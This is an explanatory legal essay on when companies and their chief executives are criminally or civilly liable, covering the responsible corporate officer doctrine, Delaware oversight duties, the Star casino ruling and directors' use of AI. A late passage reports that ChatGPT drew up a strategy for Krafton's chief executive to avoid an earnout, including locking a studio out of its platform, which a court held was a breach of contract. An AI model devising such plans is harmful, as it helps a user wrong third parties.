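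In 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings became the first company convicted under the Act, after a trial pit collapsed on a young geologist, Alex Wright. The judge fined it £385,000. The company was very small, and its managing director was also charged with manslaughter, but the court halted his prosecution because he was seriously ill.

### Fines and deferred prosecution

Courts punish companies mainly with fines. In America the maximum fine is the amount in the statute that creates the offence or, if larger, twice the gain or loss the crime caused. English courts can impose unlimited fines for most serious offences and consider the company's turnover when setting them. A convicted company can also lose its right to bid for government contracts, which may hurt it more than the fine.

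Prosecutors often settle instead. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge, suspend it while the company pays a penalty, cooperates and reforms, and drop it if the company keeps its promises. American prosecutors can do this with little supervision from a judge. In England, where such agreements have been available since 2014, a judge has to find that the agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair. English prosecutors can offer them only to organisations, and largely for economic crimes. Osborne Clarke notes that Parliament did not extend the list of eligible offences when it passed section 250. Prosecutors therefore can't offer an agreement for most of the offences that a company can now commit through a senior manager, and must either prosecute in full or not prosecute.

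A company can settle a case that would fail against its executives. Tesco's British retail subsidiary agreed in 2017 to pay a £129 million penalty over false accounting. Prosecutors also charged three of its former executives, and the courts acquitted all three. Even if the evidence is doubtful, a company may reasonably pay to end an investigation that is frightening its investors, but an individual who faces prison has a strong reason to contest the charges.

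### Convicting an officer

A chief executive is most clearly liable for a crime when they take part in it. An executive who orders, helps or encourages an offence is guilty along with the person who carries it out, and can receive the same sentence. Conspiracy requires an agreement with at least one other person to commit the crime. In each case, the prosecutor has to prove the executive's own knowledge and intention, so being in charge is not enough.

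An executive proven to have knowingly broken the law can receive a very long prison sentence. Stewart Parnell ran the Peanut Corporation of America, whose peanut products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 that officials linked to nine deaths. A jury found that Parnell had knowingly sold contaminated food and conspired to deceive customers about it, and in 2015 a federal judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

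Many British statutes reach officers who did less than this. Once the company has committed an offence, an officer is also guilty if it happened with his or her "consent or connivance", and under some statutes if it was "attributable to any neglect" on the officer's part. Consent means knowing the facts and agreeing to what is happening, connivance means knowing the facts and ignoring it, and neglect means failing to do something the officer's position required, even without knowing the facts. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and the Food Safety Act 1990 include neglect, but the Fraud Act 2006 and the Bribery Act 2010 cover only consent and connivance.

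Even neglect is hard to prove against the head of a large organisation. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords said that a jury could readily infer neglect where the officer directly controlled the circumstances that created the danger, but less easily the further those circumstances lay from the officer's own area of responsibility. A managing director who is on the factory floor every day is therefore easier to convict than one who only reads quarterly reports about it.

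Two offences apply specifically to people in senior posts. The first is in section 906 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Chief executives and chief financial officers must certify in writing that every periodic report containing financial statements complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's condition. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful.

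The signature makes it harder for an executive to claim that somebody else was in charge of the accounts, but prosecutors must still prove knowledge. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to their part in a huge accounting fraud, and some of them testified that Scrushy knew about it. The jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. Section 906 also covers only financial reporting, so a chief executive who signs a false statement about a product's safety breaks it only if the falsehood also makes the financial report misleading.

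Britain created an offence for the heads of failed banks in response to the financial crisis. Under section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, in force since March 2016, a senior manager of a bank, building society or large investment firm can be convicted for taking, agreeing to or failing to try to prevent a decision that causes the institution to fail. The manager must have been aware of the risk of failure, and his or her conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. The maximum sentence is seven years. The offence would be very hard to prove, because the prosecutor would have to show that a particular decision caused the collapse, and banks usually fail after many decisions and a general loss of confidence. There is no known conviction under the section.

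### The responsible corporate officer

American food and drug law goes further than any of these. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an officer who had the power to prevent an offence and did not, even if he or she neither took part in it nor knew about it.

The doctrine began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. The company sent an out-of-state doctor a bottle of laxative tablets with a misleading label, and also shipped a bottle of digitalis tablets that were less than half the stated strength. Dotterweich had no personal connection with either shipment beyond a general instruction to staff to fill doctors' orders. The jury convicted him on three counts but, inexplicably, failed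 to agree about the company. The judge fined him $500 a count, suspended two of the three fines, and put him on probation for 60 days.

Dotterweich won his first appeal, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co* (1942). The statute made it an offence for "any person" to ship a misbranded drug, even unknowingly, and the majority found nothing in its wording that separated senior employees from junior ones. If Dotterweich was guilty, so was the shipping clerk who innocently packed the bottle. The majority thought Congress could not have meant that, and concluded that only the drug dealer, in this case the company, could commit the offence.

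The Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. It held that everyone who has "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction commits the offence. Congress, the majority reasoned, had chosen to put the hardship on people who could at least find out about the dangers rather than on a "wholly helpless" public. The majority refused to say which employees had a responsible share, and left that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy argued in dissent that guilt is personal, and that a court should not impute it to someone with no knowledge of the wrong unless Congress has clearly said so.

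Thirty-two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court elaborated on the rule in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rats in the Philadelphia warehouse. At the end of 1971 its inspectors found rodent droppings throughout the Baltimore warehouse, and they found contaminated food there again in March 1972. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive than they were already doing. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

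The justices upheld the conviction by six votes to three. The prosecution has to prove that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and that the officer failed to do so. The title of chief executive does not by itself prove guilt. The law does not demand the impossible, so an officer can plead that he or she was "powerless" to prevent the violation. If the officer produces some evidence of this, the government must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The 1970 letter weakened Park's position because he had learned from it that his system of delegation was failing, and largely the same people looked after both warehouses. The majority remarked that a chief executive might be able to keep 16 warehouses free of rats even if he could not control daily conditions in 874 shops.

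For decades the usual penalties were small fines, although in 1943 a court sent the president of an egg company to prison for three months. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) showed that prison was still possible. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 contaminated eggs from its farms made about 56,000 people ill with salmonella, by the official estimate. Inspectors found manure piled to the rafters and live rodents in the laying areas. Employees had falsified safety records and bribed an inspector. The company pleaded guilty to bribery, selling misbranded eggs with intent to defraud, and selling adulterated eggs. Katten's *DeCoster Decision* gives its fine as $6.8 million.

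Both DeCosters pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. The government accepted that they had not known the company was shipping contaminated eggs. The trial judge still sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine, because tests of the barns had come back positive since 2006 and the company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010.

The appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one, but the three judges disagreed about what the doctrine requires. Judge Diana Murphy held that the DeCosters were being punished for their own negligent failure to prevent the outbreak, not for what their subordinates did. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result because he read *Park* itself as requiring negligence, and he warned that imprisoning someone purely for a subordinate's crime would raise serious constitutional doubts. Judge Arlen Beam,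 dissenting, would have allowed no prison sentence without a guilty mind. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so whether a prosecutor has to prove negligence remains unsettled.

The doctrine covers only certain regulatory offences, mainly concerning food, drugs, medical devices and pollution. Congress wrote the phrase "responsible corporate officer" into the Clean Water Act. *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus* (Hasnas, 2019) reports that one executive received three years in prison and a $1.3 million fine under the Act for a negligent violation. In May 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to consider civil rather than criminal enforcement when a regulatory offence requires no proof of fault, but it did not change the statutes or overrule the cases.

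### Contaminated flour leaves a warehouse

Suppose a grocery company has a dozen warehouses. In March a food inspector writes to the chief executive about rats in one of them. The chief executive passes the letter to the head of operations, who replies that the problem is solved. In June a worker at a second warehouse notices gnawed sacks of flour. The supervisor says to clear the dock, so the worker loads the sacks, which go to shops in another state. Nobody above the supervisor knows about the gnawed sacks.

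Under American law the prosecutor first has to prove that the flour was adulterated and that it entered interstate commerce. Food stored in insanitary conditions where it may have become contaminated counts as adulterated, even if nobody fell ill.

The statute literally covers the worker, because it applies to "any person" and does not require knowledge. The appeals court was troubled in 1942 by the same problem in the case of a shipping clerk. Since *Dotterweich*, the only real protection for such workers has been the prosecutor's good sense and the jury's view of who had a responsible share in the violation. Someone who loads sacks on a supervisor's orders has little authority over the condition of a warehouse, so charging that person would be legally doubtful as well as unkind.

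The company is easy to convict because the worker and the supervisor were doing their jobs for its benefit, and the basic offence requires no mental state. A written policy against shipping damaged food would not be a defence. If the warehouse manager had also forged a cleaning certificate to mislead a customer, the offence would become a felony that requires intent to defraud. The manager's intent would count as the company's, even if head office had forbidden forgery.

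The misdemeanour charge against the chief executive depends on the March letter. The prosecutor would show that the chief executive had authority over sanitation in every warehouse, that the letter warned that the system was failing, and that the chief executive accepted an assurance from the person whose work was in question. The chief executive could answer that the letter concerned a different building with different staff, and that no reasonable person would have done more. If *Park* requires negligence, a jury that believes this should acquit. If powerlessness is the only defence, the chief executive could still be guilty, having had the authority to send an inspector to all twelve warehouses. The felony charge would fail because the chief executive knew nothing about the forged certificate.

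In England, the main food-safety offences do not require knowledge, but the company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. It could still argue, as in *Nattrass*, that it had a sound system which one supervisor ignored, and that may be enough for an acquittal. The chief executive would be guilty only if the company was and the prosecutor also proved the chief executive's consent, connivance or neglect. Only neglect is plausible, and the letter would again be the main evidence. If the forger was senior enough, for instance a regional manager running a third of the warehouses, section 250 would make the company guilty of that manager's fraud, with no due-diligence defence. This would not strengthen the case against the chief executive.

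### Is it just to punish an officer for what subordinates did?

John Hasnas, a professor of ethics and law at Georgetown, would abolish most of this liability. He thinks that punishing a company is unjust because the fine falls on customers, employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong, an argument that the railroad's lawyers lost in 1909. He also thinks that an executive who played no part in an employee's crime should not be punished for it. He sums up both views by saying that "only criminals should be subject to criminal punishment". *Strict Vicarious Criminal Liability for Corporations and Corporate Executives* (2014) takes a similar view of both kinds of liability. It proposes that courts should impose neither unless a statute clearly provides for it, and should accept a good compliance policy as a defence.

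The usual reply is that the officer is punished for a personal failure. The person who runs the company can have a warehouse inspected, which shoppers cannot do. The officer voluntarily took a post with that power and so has a duty to use it. In *Park*, the justices said that the public has a right to expect this of anyone who takes such a post in a business affecting its health. On this view, the doctrine is the opposite of a liability sink, because blame falls on someone who had the power to prevent the harm.

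The reply works well for Park and the DeCosters, who had warnings and the authority to act on them, but less well for Dotterweich. The opinions contain no mention of a warning that he ignored, and it is hard to say what he should have done differently, short of testing every bottle he bought. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the doctrine requires negligence. If it does, Hasnas has little to object to, since he accepts that executives who fail to take reasonable care may be punished. Without that requirement, an officer who took every reasonable precaution can still be convicted. The power to prevent harm is a poor justification for that, because an officer could prevent almost any harm by closing the business.

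There is also a problem of proof that the reply does not address. The DeCosters had agreed to let the judge find the facts for sentencing on the balance of probabilities, so the negligence that two appeal judges relied on to justify prison had not been proved to a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

Hasnas argues mainly from consequences, and grants for the sake of argument that blaming a faultless executive makes moral sense. He borrows a distinction between "ideal entrepreneurs", who take business risks but will not break the law, and "swashbucklers", who treat legal penalties as another cost. He argues that if even careful executives can go to prison, the ideal entrepreneurs will leave for safer work and the swashbucklers will take over. Those who stay will put their effort into hiding offences instead of preventing them.

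This is possible, but Hasnas gives no evidence that it has happened in the food or drug industry, where executives have worked under the doctrine since 1943. He also overstates the loss of incentive. An executive who is liable for every contaminated shipment still has reason to prevent them, even when taking care is not a defence. His point about concealment is stronger, since an executive who discovers an old violation may be afraid to report it.

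In *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* (2014), the legal theorist Amy Sepinwall defends the doctrine on different grounds, arguing that it does not require personal guilt. By Hasnas's account, she compares executives to a relay team, whose members all win medals if the team wins and all lose them if one runner took drugs. An executive who accepts praise and bonuses for other people's successes should accept blame on the same terms. In later work she extends this to executives who could not have prevented the crime. That extension would deliberately make the chief executive a liability sink, and it abandons the best argument for the existing rule. Sepinwall recommends only very mild penalties, which suggests that even she sees a difference between this kind of blame and ordinary guilt. The relay comparison better supports making executives return their bonuses than giving them criminal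 records.

In *The Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime*, Buell (2017) accepts that senior managers can bear serious responsibility for crimes they did not commit or assist, because they shaped the company's culture, failed to police it and took lavish pay for running it. But he finds that the arguments for criminally punishing them on that basis do not satisfy the theory of criminal law.

The table sets out the rules for companies and officers. Every offence in it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

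| Who is charged, and how | Mental state | What the prosecutor has to prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, US federal law | An employee's, if the offence requires one | An employee committed the offence at work, partly for the company's benefit | Fine |
| Company, UK section 250 | A senior manager's, if the offence requires one | A senior manager committed the offence within actual or apparent authority | Fine, unlimited for most serious offences |
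| Company, UK corporate manslaughter | None, but the breach of duty must be gross | The way the organisation ran its activities caused a death, and senior management's part was substantial | Unlimited fine, plus orders to correct the fault and publicise the conviction |
| Officer, taking part, aiding or conspiring | The officer's own knowledge or intent | The officer committed, assisted or agreed to the crime | Usually the same as for the main offender |
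| Officer, UK consent, connivance or neglect | Knowledge for consent and connivance, none for neglect | The company committed the offence, and the officer allowed it or failed in a duty to prevent it | Two years in prison under food and workplace-safety law |
| Officer, US section 906 | Knowledge or wilfulness | The officer certified a financial report knowing that it did not comply | 10 years and $1 million, or 20 years and $5 million if wilful |
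| Officer, UK failed-bank offence | Awareness of the risk of failure | Conduct far below the expected standard, and a decision that caused the failure | Seven years and an unlimited fine |
| Officer, US responsible corporate officer doctrine (food and drugs) | None, or negligence on some judges' reading | The officer had authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not | One year and $100,000 for a first offence that causes no death |

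## When can the company be sued, and when can its chief executive?

When a software-controlled heater burns down a house, the obvious defendant in a civil case is the company that made it. The homeowner can claim that the heater was defective, that an engineer's carelessness at work makes the company vicariously liable, or that the company itself was negligent, for instance because it had no proper procedure for testing software.

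The company is vicariously liable for the engineer because it is the employer, while the chief executive is only another employee and is not vicariously liable. To win against the chief executive, the homeowner needs evidence of what that person did or knew. The homeowner has little to gain from finding it, since the company is usually richer and owes the whole sum anyway.

Petrin (2026) explains in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that British and Canadian courts generally base a company's liability on wrongs committed by humans, so a claim fails if nobody did anything wrong, unless strict liability applies. Some American courts are more willing to combine what several employees did or knew. Petrin expects AI to make the British approach harder to apply, because the machine's act may be only remotely connected to any human mistake. But he thinks cases with nobody to sue will be rare,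 because somebody will usually have designed, tested, chosen or supervised the system badly.

### Wrongs the chief executive takes part in

Chief executives are liable for their own wrongs, like anyone else. In 2002 the House of Lords held the managing director of a small trading company personally liable for giving a bank documents he knew to be false, even though he did so on the company's behalf. It is harder to hold an individual personally liable for carelessness. In 1998 the Lords refused to make the managing director of a health-food franchiser pay for its negligent profit forecasts, because he had never personally taken responsibility to the customers for them.

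An executive can also be liable for getting the company to do something wrongful. The UK Supreme Court limited this liability in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024). A clothing company had infringed a trade mark, for which a company is liable even without fault, and the claimant wanted its two directors to pay as well. The court refused because the directors had not known the facts that made the company's conduct wrongful. On that reasoning, if an English chief executive approves an AI system without knowing that it copies a rival's trade marks, only the company is liable.

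The law varies among American states, but courts commonly hold officers liable for wrongs they took part in, directed or authorised, and a job title alone is not enough.

### Consumer protection

American consumer-protection law reaches executives more easily. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, can sue an individual alongside the company. In the western states, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind the lower courts, it has to prove two things:

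1. The individual took part directly in the unlawful practice or had authority to control it.
2. The individual knew about the misrepresentation, was recklessly indifferent to whether it was true, or was aware that fraud was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out.

The FTC does not have to prove that the individual intended to deceive anyone. The Fourth Circuit, which covers several eastern states, uses a looser test. It is enough there that the individual should have known about the deception, according to Justia's *FTC v. Ross* (2014).

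A chief executive nearly always has authority to control what the company does, so these cases tend to depend on what the executive knew, which is easy to prove in a small company. The Ninth Circuit held the chief executive and sole owner of OMICS, a publisher of scientific journals, personally liable for its deceptive practices. The court noted that he answered complaints and received weekly updates on the whole business (opinion reproduced on FindLaw).

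Executives of large companies had little to fear from this rule until the FTC sued Amazon and three of its managers. It accused them of signing people up for Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. On 17 September 2025 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that if Amazon had broken the law, two of the three, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, were personally liable too. Orrick's *Amazon Ruling Marks New Era of Personal Liability for Execs* (2025) says this appears to be the first such ruling against executives of a large public company.

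Amazon had told the FTC that Lindsay and Ghani were among the people most responsible for decisions about how customers joined and left Prime. Both had received a long memorandum about customers' problems with it. They argued that authority was spread across many teams and that the practices began before they took charge. The judge rejected both arguments because the FTC does not have to show that an executive had sole control, and an executive who continues a deceptive practice for years can be liable even if someone else started it.

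The judge left it to a jury to decide whether the third manager, Russell Grandinetti, was personally liable. About 30,000 people worked under him, and the Prime organisation had not reported to him directly until 2021. So the breadth of his job made personal liability harder to prove, and most chief executives would benefit from the same difficulty. The FTC did not sue Amazon's chief executive.

Amazon settled within days. The FTC announced that the company would pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to customers. Lindsay and Ghani are parties to the order, but the money comes from Amazon.

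### Misleading investors

Investors can sue a chief executive for securities fraud, and they usually sue the company too. Under the main American rule, they have to prove that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money because they relied on it. A second provision makes people who control a company liable for its violations unless they acted in good faith. Chief executives are exposed to these suits because they sign the company's reports and make many of its statements to investors.

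These suits are about what the company told investors, so an accident is relevant only if someone misled them about the risk. Shareholders have sued Boeing and some of its executives over safety statements they made before a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024. On 4 August 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, the Fourth Circuit found that the shareholders had no sound way of calculating damages for the whole group and reversed an order that had let them sue as a class. The case itself continues.

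British law gives executives more protection here. Investors misled by a listed company's annual report can recover only from the company, which may then claim against the director responsible. This limit does not apply to prospectuses.

Ordinary fraud law also applies to claims about AI. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a ruling by Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the important American company cases. If a company attracts investment by presenting its AI as a working product when it is not, the company or an individual could be liable for fraud. A claim about what a product already does is a statement of fact, so it is easier to sue over than a prediction that AI will transform an industry.

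### Duties owed to the company

Directors and officers also owe duties to the company itself. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act honestly in the company's interests. If a chief executive breaks one of these duties, the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to bring it.

Boards rarely want to sue themselves or the chief executive they chose. The law therefore allows a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, so the homeowner gets nothing from such a case, even if it arises from the same fire.

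In Delaware, the business judgment rule protects directors whose decisions merely turn out badly. Courts presume that the directors informed themselves before making a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed that it was best for the company. Shareholders will almost certainly lose unless they rebut this presumption by showing a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence in gathering information.

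The best-known case in which directors lost this protection is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The board of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. The directors had not read the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent.

This alarmed directors and their insurers, and in 1986 Delaware passed section 102(b)(7) of its company law. It lets a company add a clause to its charter that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal gain. Most large Delaware companies have one.

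In 2022 Delaware extended section 102(b)(7) to senior officers, including chief executives, but gave them less protection than directors. A charter clause under this section can protect an officer only when shareholders sue on their own behalf, for example over misleading information about a merger. The officer can still have to pay for gross negligence if the company sues, or if shareholders sue on its behalf in a derivative suit. A chief executive who also sits on the board has the directors' stronger protection only for actions taken as a director. So if a board and its chief executive are equally careless, the chief executive may be the only one who has to pay.

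Britain doesn't allow such clauses for directors at all. Under the Companies Act 2006, any provision that exempts a director from liability to the company for negligence is void. (Who bears the cost once an executive is liable is a separate matter, since companies can often reimburse their executives or insure them.)

### The oversight duty

The business judgment rule protects decisions, so it doesn't help a board that never considered a problem. Delaware's courts judge such a board under the oversight duty, which they have developed in a series of cases since 1996.

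Caremark was a health-care company that paid about $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its shareholders sued the directors, who settled without paying anything. Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement and explained that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. But *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes him as calling a claim that directors had breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

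The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the oversight duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, shareholders have to prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a reasonable compliance system, even though the system had failed.

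*Stone* also classified the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. A clause under section 102(b)(7) therefore does not protect against an oversight claim, which is a large part of why such claims attract shareholders' lawyers.

For years hardly any of these claims got past the first stage. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a company that made only ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its ice cream killed three people, and it had to recall all its products. Shareholders alleged that managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, while the board had no food-safety committee, did not require managers to report to it on food safety, and did not discuss the subject regularly. Blue Bell answered that it had complied with food regulations and passed inspections, but the Delaware Supreme Court thought this was no substitute for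 board oversight. Because food safety was "mission critical" to Blue Bell, the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves, and the court let the claim proceed.

Shareholders still have to prove bad faith when the risk is central to the business, but it is easier to infer, because a board with no means of hearing about the one danger that could destroy the company looks as if it was not trying. In 2021 the Court of Chancery reasoned the same way about Boeing's board, which had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes and did not discuss the subject regularly. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

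In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled in a McDonald's case that officers also owe the oversight duty. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. Laster reasoned that officers are better placed than directors to notice trouble because they run the business day to day. Officers must oversee their own areas and report serious warnings upwards, and a chief executive's area is the whole company. Officers, like directors, are liable only if they acted in bad faith.

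Several claims have since survived early attempts to dismiss them. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes one from September 2025 against the board and officers of Teligent, a drug maker that went bankrupt. In 2026 the same court ruled that directors and senior officers could be liable for failing to respond in good faith to clear warnings of sexual misconduct, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial on 16 July 2025, and the defendants settled on the second day. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, thinks this may have been Delaware's first trial of an oversight claim involving a public company's director.

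### Why oversight claims usually fail

Shareholders have to set out detailed facts suggesting bad faith before they can question witnesses or demand the company's emails. They can first use a statutory right to inspect the company's records, but in 2025 Delaware largely limited that right to formal documents such as board minutes, which rarely record anyone deciding to ignore a warning.

Shareholders also have to show that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. This requirement ended the case against Fairhurst. Weeks after the January ruling, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the harassment problem. The directors could then decide impartially whether the company should sue Fairhurst, so the shareholders had no right to make that decision for them.

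A working system of oversight is usually a sufficient defence, even if it fails to prevent a disaster. After the two crashes, Boeing's board made several reforms, including a committee on aerospace safety (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision Reaffirming That Caremark Liability Turns on Bad Faith*, 2026). The reforms did not keep an aircraft from leaving the factory without its bolts, but they protected the directors in court when shareholders sued over the 2024 blowout. The court dismissed the claims on 13 August 2026. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon conclude from the ruling that bad faith remains hard to plead even after an event that makes headlines (*Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026).

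Delaware's judges distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk. They have been very reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a loss that involved no illegality. The 2022 ruling on SolarWinds, a software company, is probably the closest precedent for AI. Hackers had inserted malicious code into its product and used it to reach government agencies and large companies. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack. The court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but dismissed the claim because the directors had not broken any law or knowingly neglected their duty.

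### The Star casino case

Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can sue directors and officers for carelessness. Section 180(1) of the Corporations Act requires them to use the care and diligence of a reasonable person in the same position. ASIC doesn't have to prove bad faith or persuade the board to act.

In December 2022 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) sued eleven current and former directors and officers of Star Entertainment, a casino company. Star's largest source of high-spending gamblers was Suncity, a junket agency that ran a private gaming room at the Sydney casino. Suncity's turnover at Star reached about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year. ASIC's *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* also describes how customers obtained over A$900 million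 with China UnionPay cards, although the card company prohibited their use for gambling. Star concealed this from its bank with misleading statements.

On 5 March 2026, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that Star's former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had breached his duty in four of the seven instances that ASIC alleged (Hanrahan 2026, *ASIC and The Star*). Bekier had not dealt properly with a KPMG report on weaknesses in Star's money-laundering controls. He had also failed to manage the risks from Suncity's gaming room, to manage the card problem properly, and to take that problem to the board. Lee cleared him over the credit that Star extended to two junkets and over its dealings with another customer. Lee upheld all three of ASIC's claims against Paula Martin, the company's most senior lawyer.

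All seven non-executive directors won their cases. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that they were entitled to rely on Bekier and Martin to tell them about serious risks, and neither had done so. Some of the information was in the board papers, but it was buried in appendices or played down in the chief executive's reports. Lee (2026) later insisted in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* that clearing the directors did not endorse how the board had worked, and that he had seen little sign of vigilance.

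ASIC's *26-123MR Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* lists the penalties. Lee ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. Martin must pay A$400,000 and is banned for seven years. They must also pay 45 percent of ASIC's costs. Two other executives, who had admitted breaches before the trial, received much lighter penalties of A$180,000 and A$60,000, with bans of 18 months and nine months. Bekier and Martin appealed on 14 July 2026.

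Bekier told the court that he had resigned in March 2022 because he thought it right to accept ultimate responsibility. He said recruiters had since told him that the case had effectively ended his chances of a senior job anywhere in the world. He gave this account in the hope of a lighter penalty, but it is an example of a chief executive bearing serious consequences for a company's failure. He does not fit the term "liability sink" very well, because Lee based his liability on warnings that had reached him personally.

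### Can directors let AI read the board papers?

AI came up in the Star case because some directors said they could not reasonably have read everything management sent them, not because it was part of the wrongdoing. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of AI in corporate governance* that these directors argued the papers ran to hundreds of pages and critical ones sometimes arrived minutes before a meeting. Lee answered that a board can and must control what it receives.

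Lee thought AI could help with the overload, and that it would be naive to deny that many directors already use it informally. Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) cites a Nasdaq survey from May 2026 in which only 8 percent of directors and executives said their board used an approved AI tool, although by some accounts about two-thirds of board members use AI in their work. Lee wanted boards to adopt formal policies instead of ignoring informal use. He advised caution about using AI summaries in place of careful reading, and said that technology "cannot displace judgment".

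These remarks do not bind later courts, because no director's liability depended on them. They suggest that a director who missed a warning because an AI summary left it out would have to explain to an Australian judge why relying on the summary was reasonable, and that lack of time to read the papers would not be a good enough reason.

Delaware directors have a statutory defence when they rely in good faith on company records, officers or carefully chosen experts. Petrin does not think this defence covers reliance on an AI tool. It also protects only directors, so a chief executive acting as an officer cannot use it. Petrin suggests treating AI like an expert. The director should choose it with reasonable care, use it in good faith and only for matters within its competence, and examine its output critically. He also cites *State v. Loomis* (2016) in support, in which Wisconsin's highest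 court let judges consider a risk-scoring algorithm in sentencing as long as a human made the decision. The comparison with sentencing is fairly weak, because a defendant facing prison has constitutional rights that a shareholder does not.

Petrin and Fasken both add that refusing to use AI could eventually become a breach too, if using AI becomes standard and clearly gives better results. This seems unlikely in Delaware, where a shareholder would have to show that working without AI was grossly negligent.

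A Delaware case from March 2026 involved a chief executive who acted on advice from ChatGPT. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds and promised the sellers up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. When most of that seemed likely to fall due, Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, looked for a way to avoid paying it. A colleague warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause would probably not cancel the payment and might lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which suggested an internal task force and later drew up a strategy that included locking the studio out of its own publishing platform. Krafton followed most of the advice and dismissed all three leaders.

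In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), the judge, Lori Will, ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period in which the sellers could earn the money. Kim's exchanges with the chatbot became evidence against Krafton, although he had deleted some of them. But the sellers sued only the company, for breach of contract, and the ruling does not decide whether Kim broke a duty to Krafton. Shareholders who argued that he did would face Delaware's business judgment rule, because an executive may honestly conclude that breaking a contract costs less than keeping it. Their argument would be stronger if they could show that he gave the decision no real thought of his own.

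### Warnings about an AI product

No court has yet ruled on how the American oversight duty applies to AI. In *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) found no such ruling in Delaware by mid-May 2026, and none is known since.

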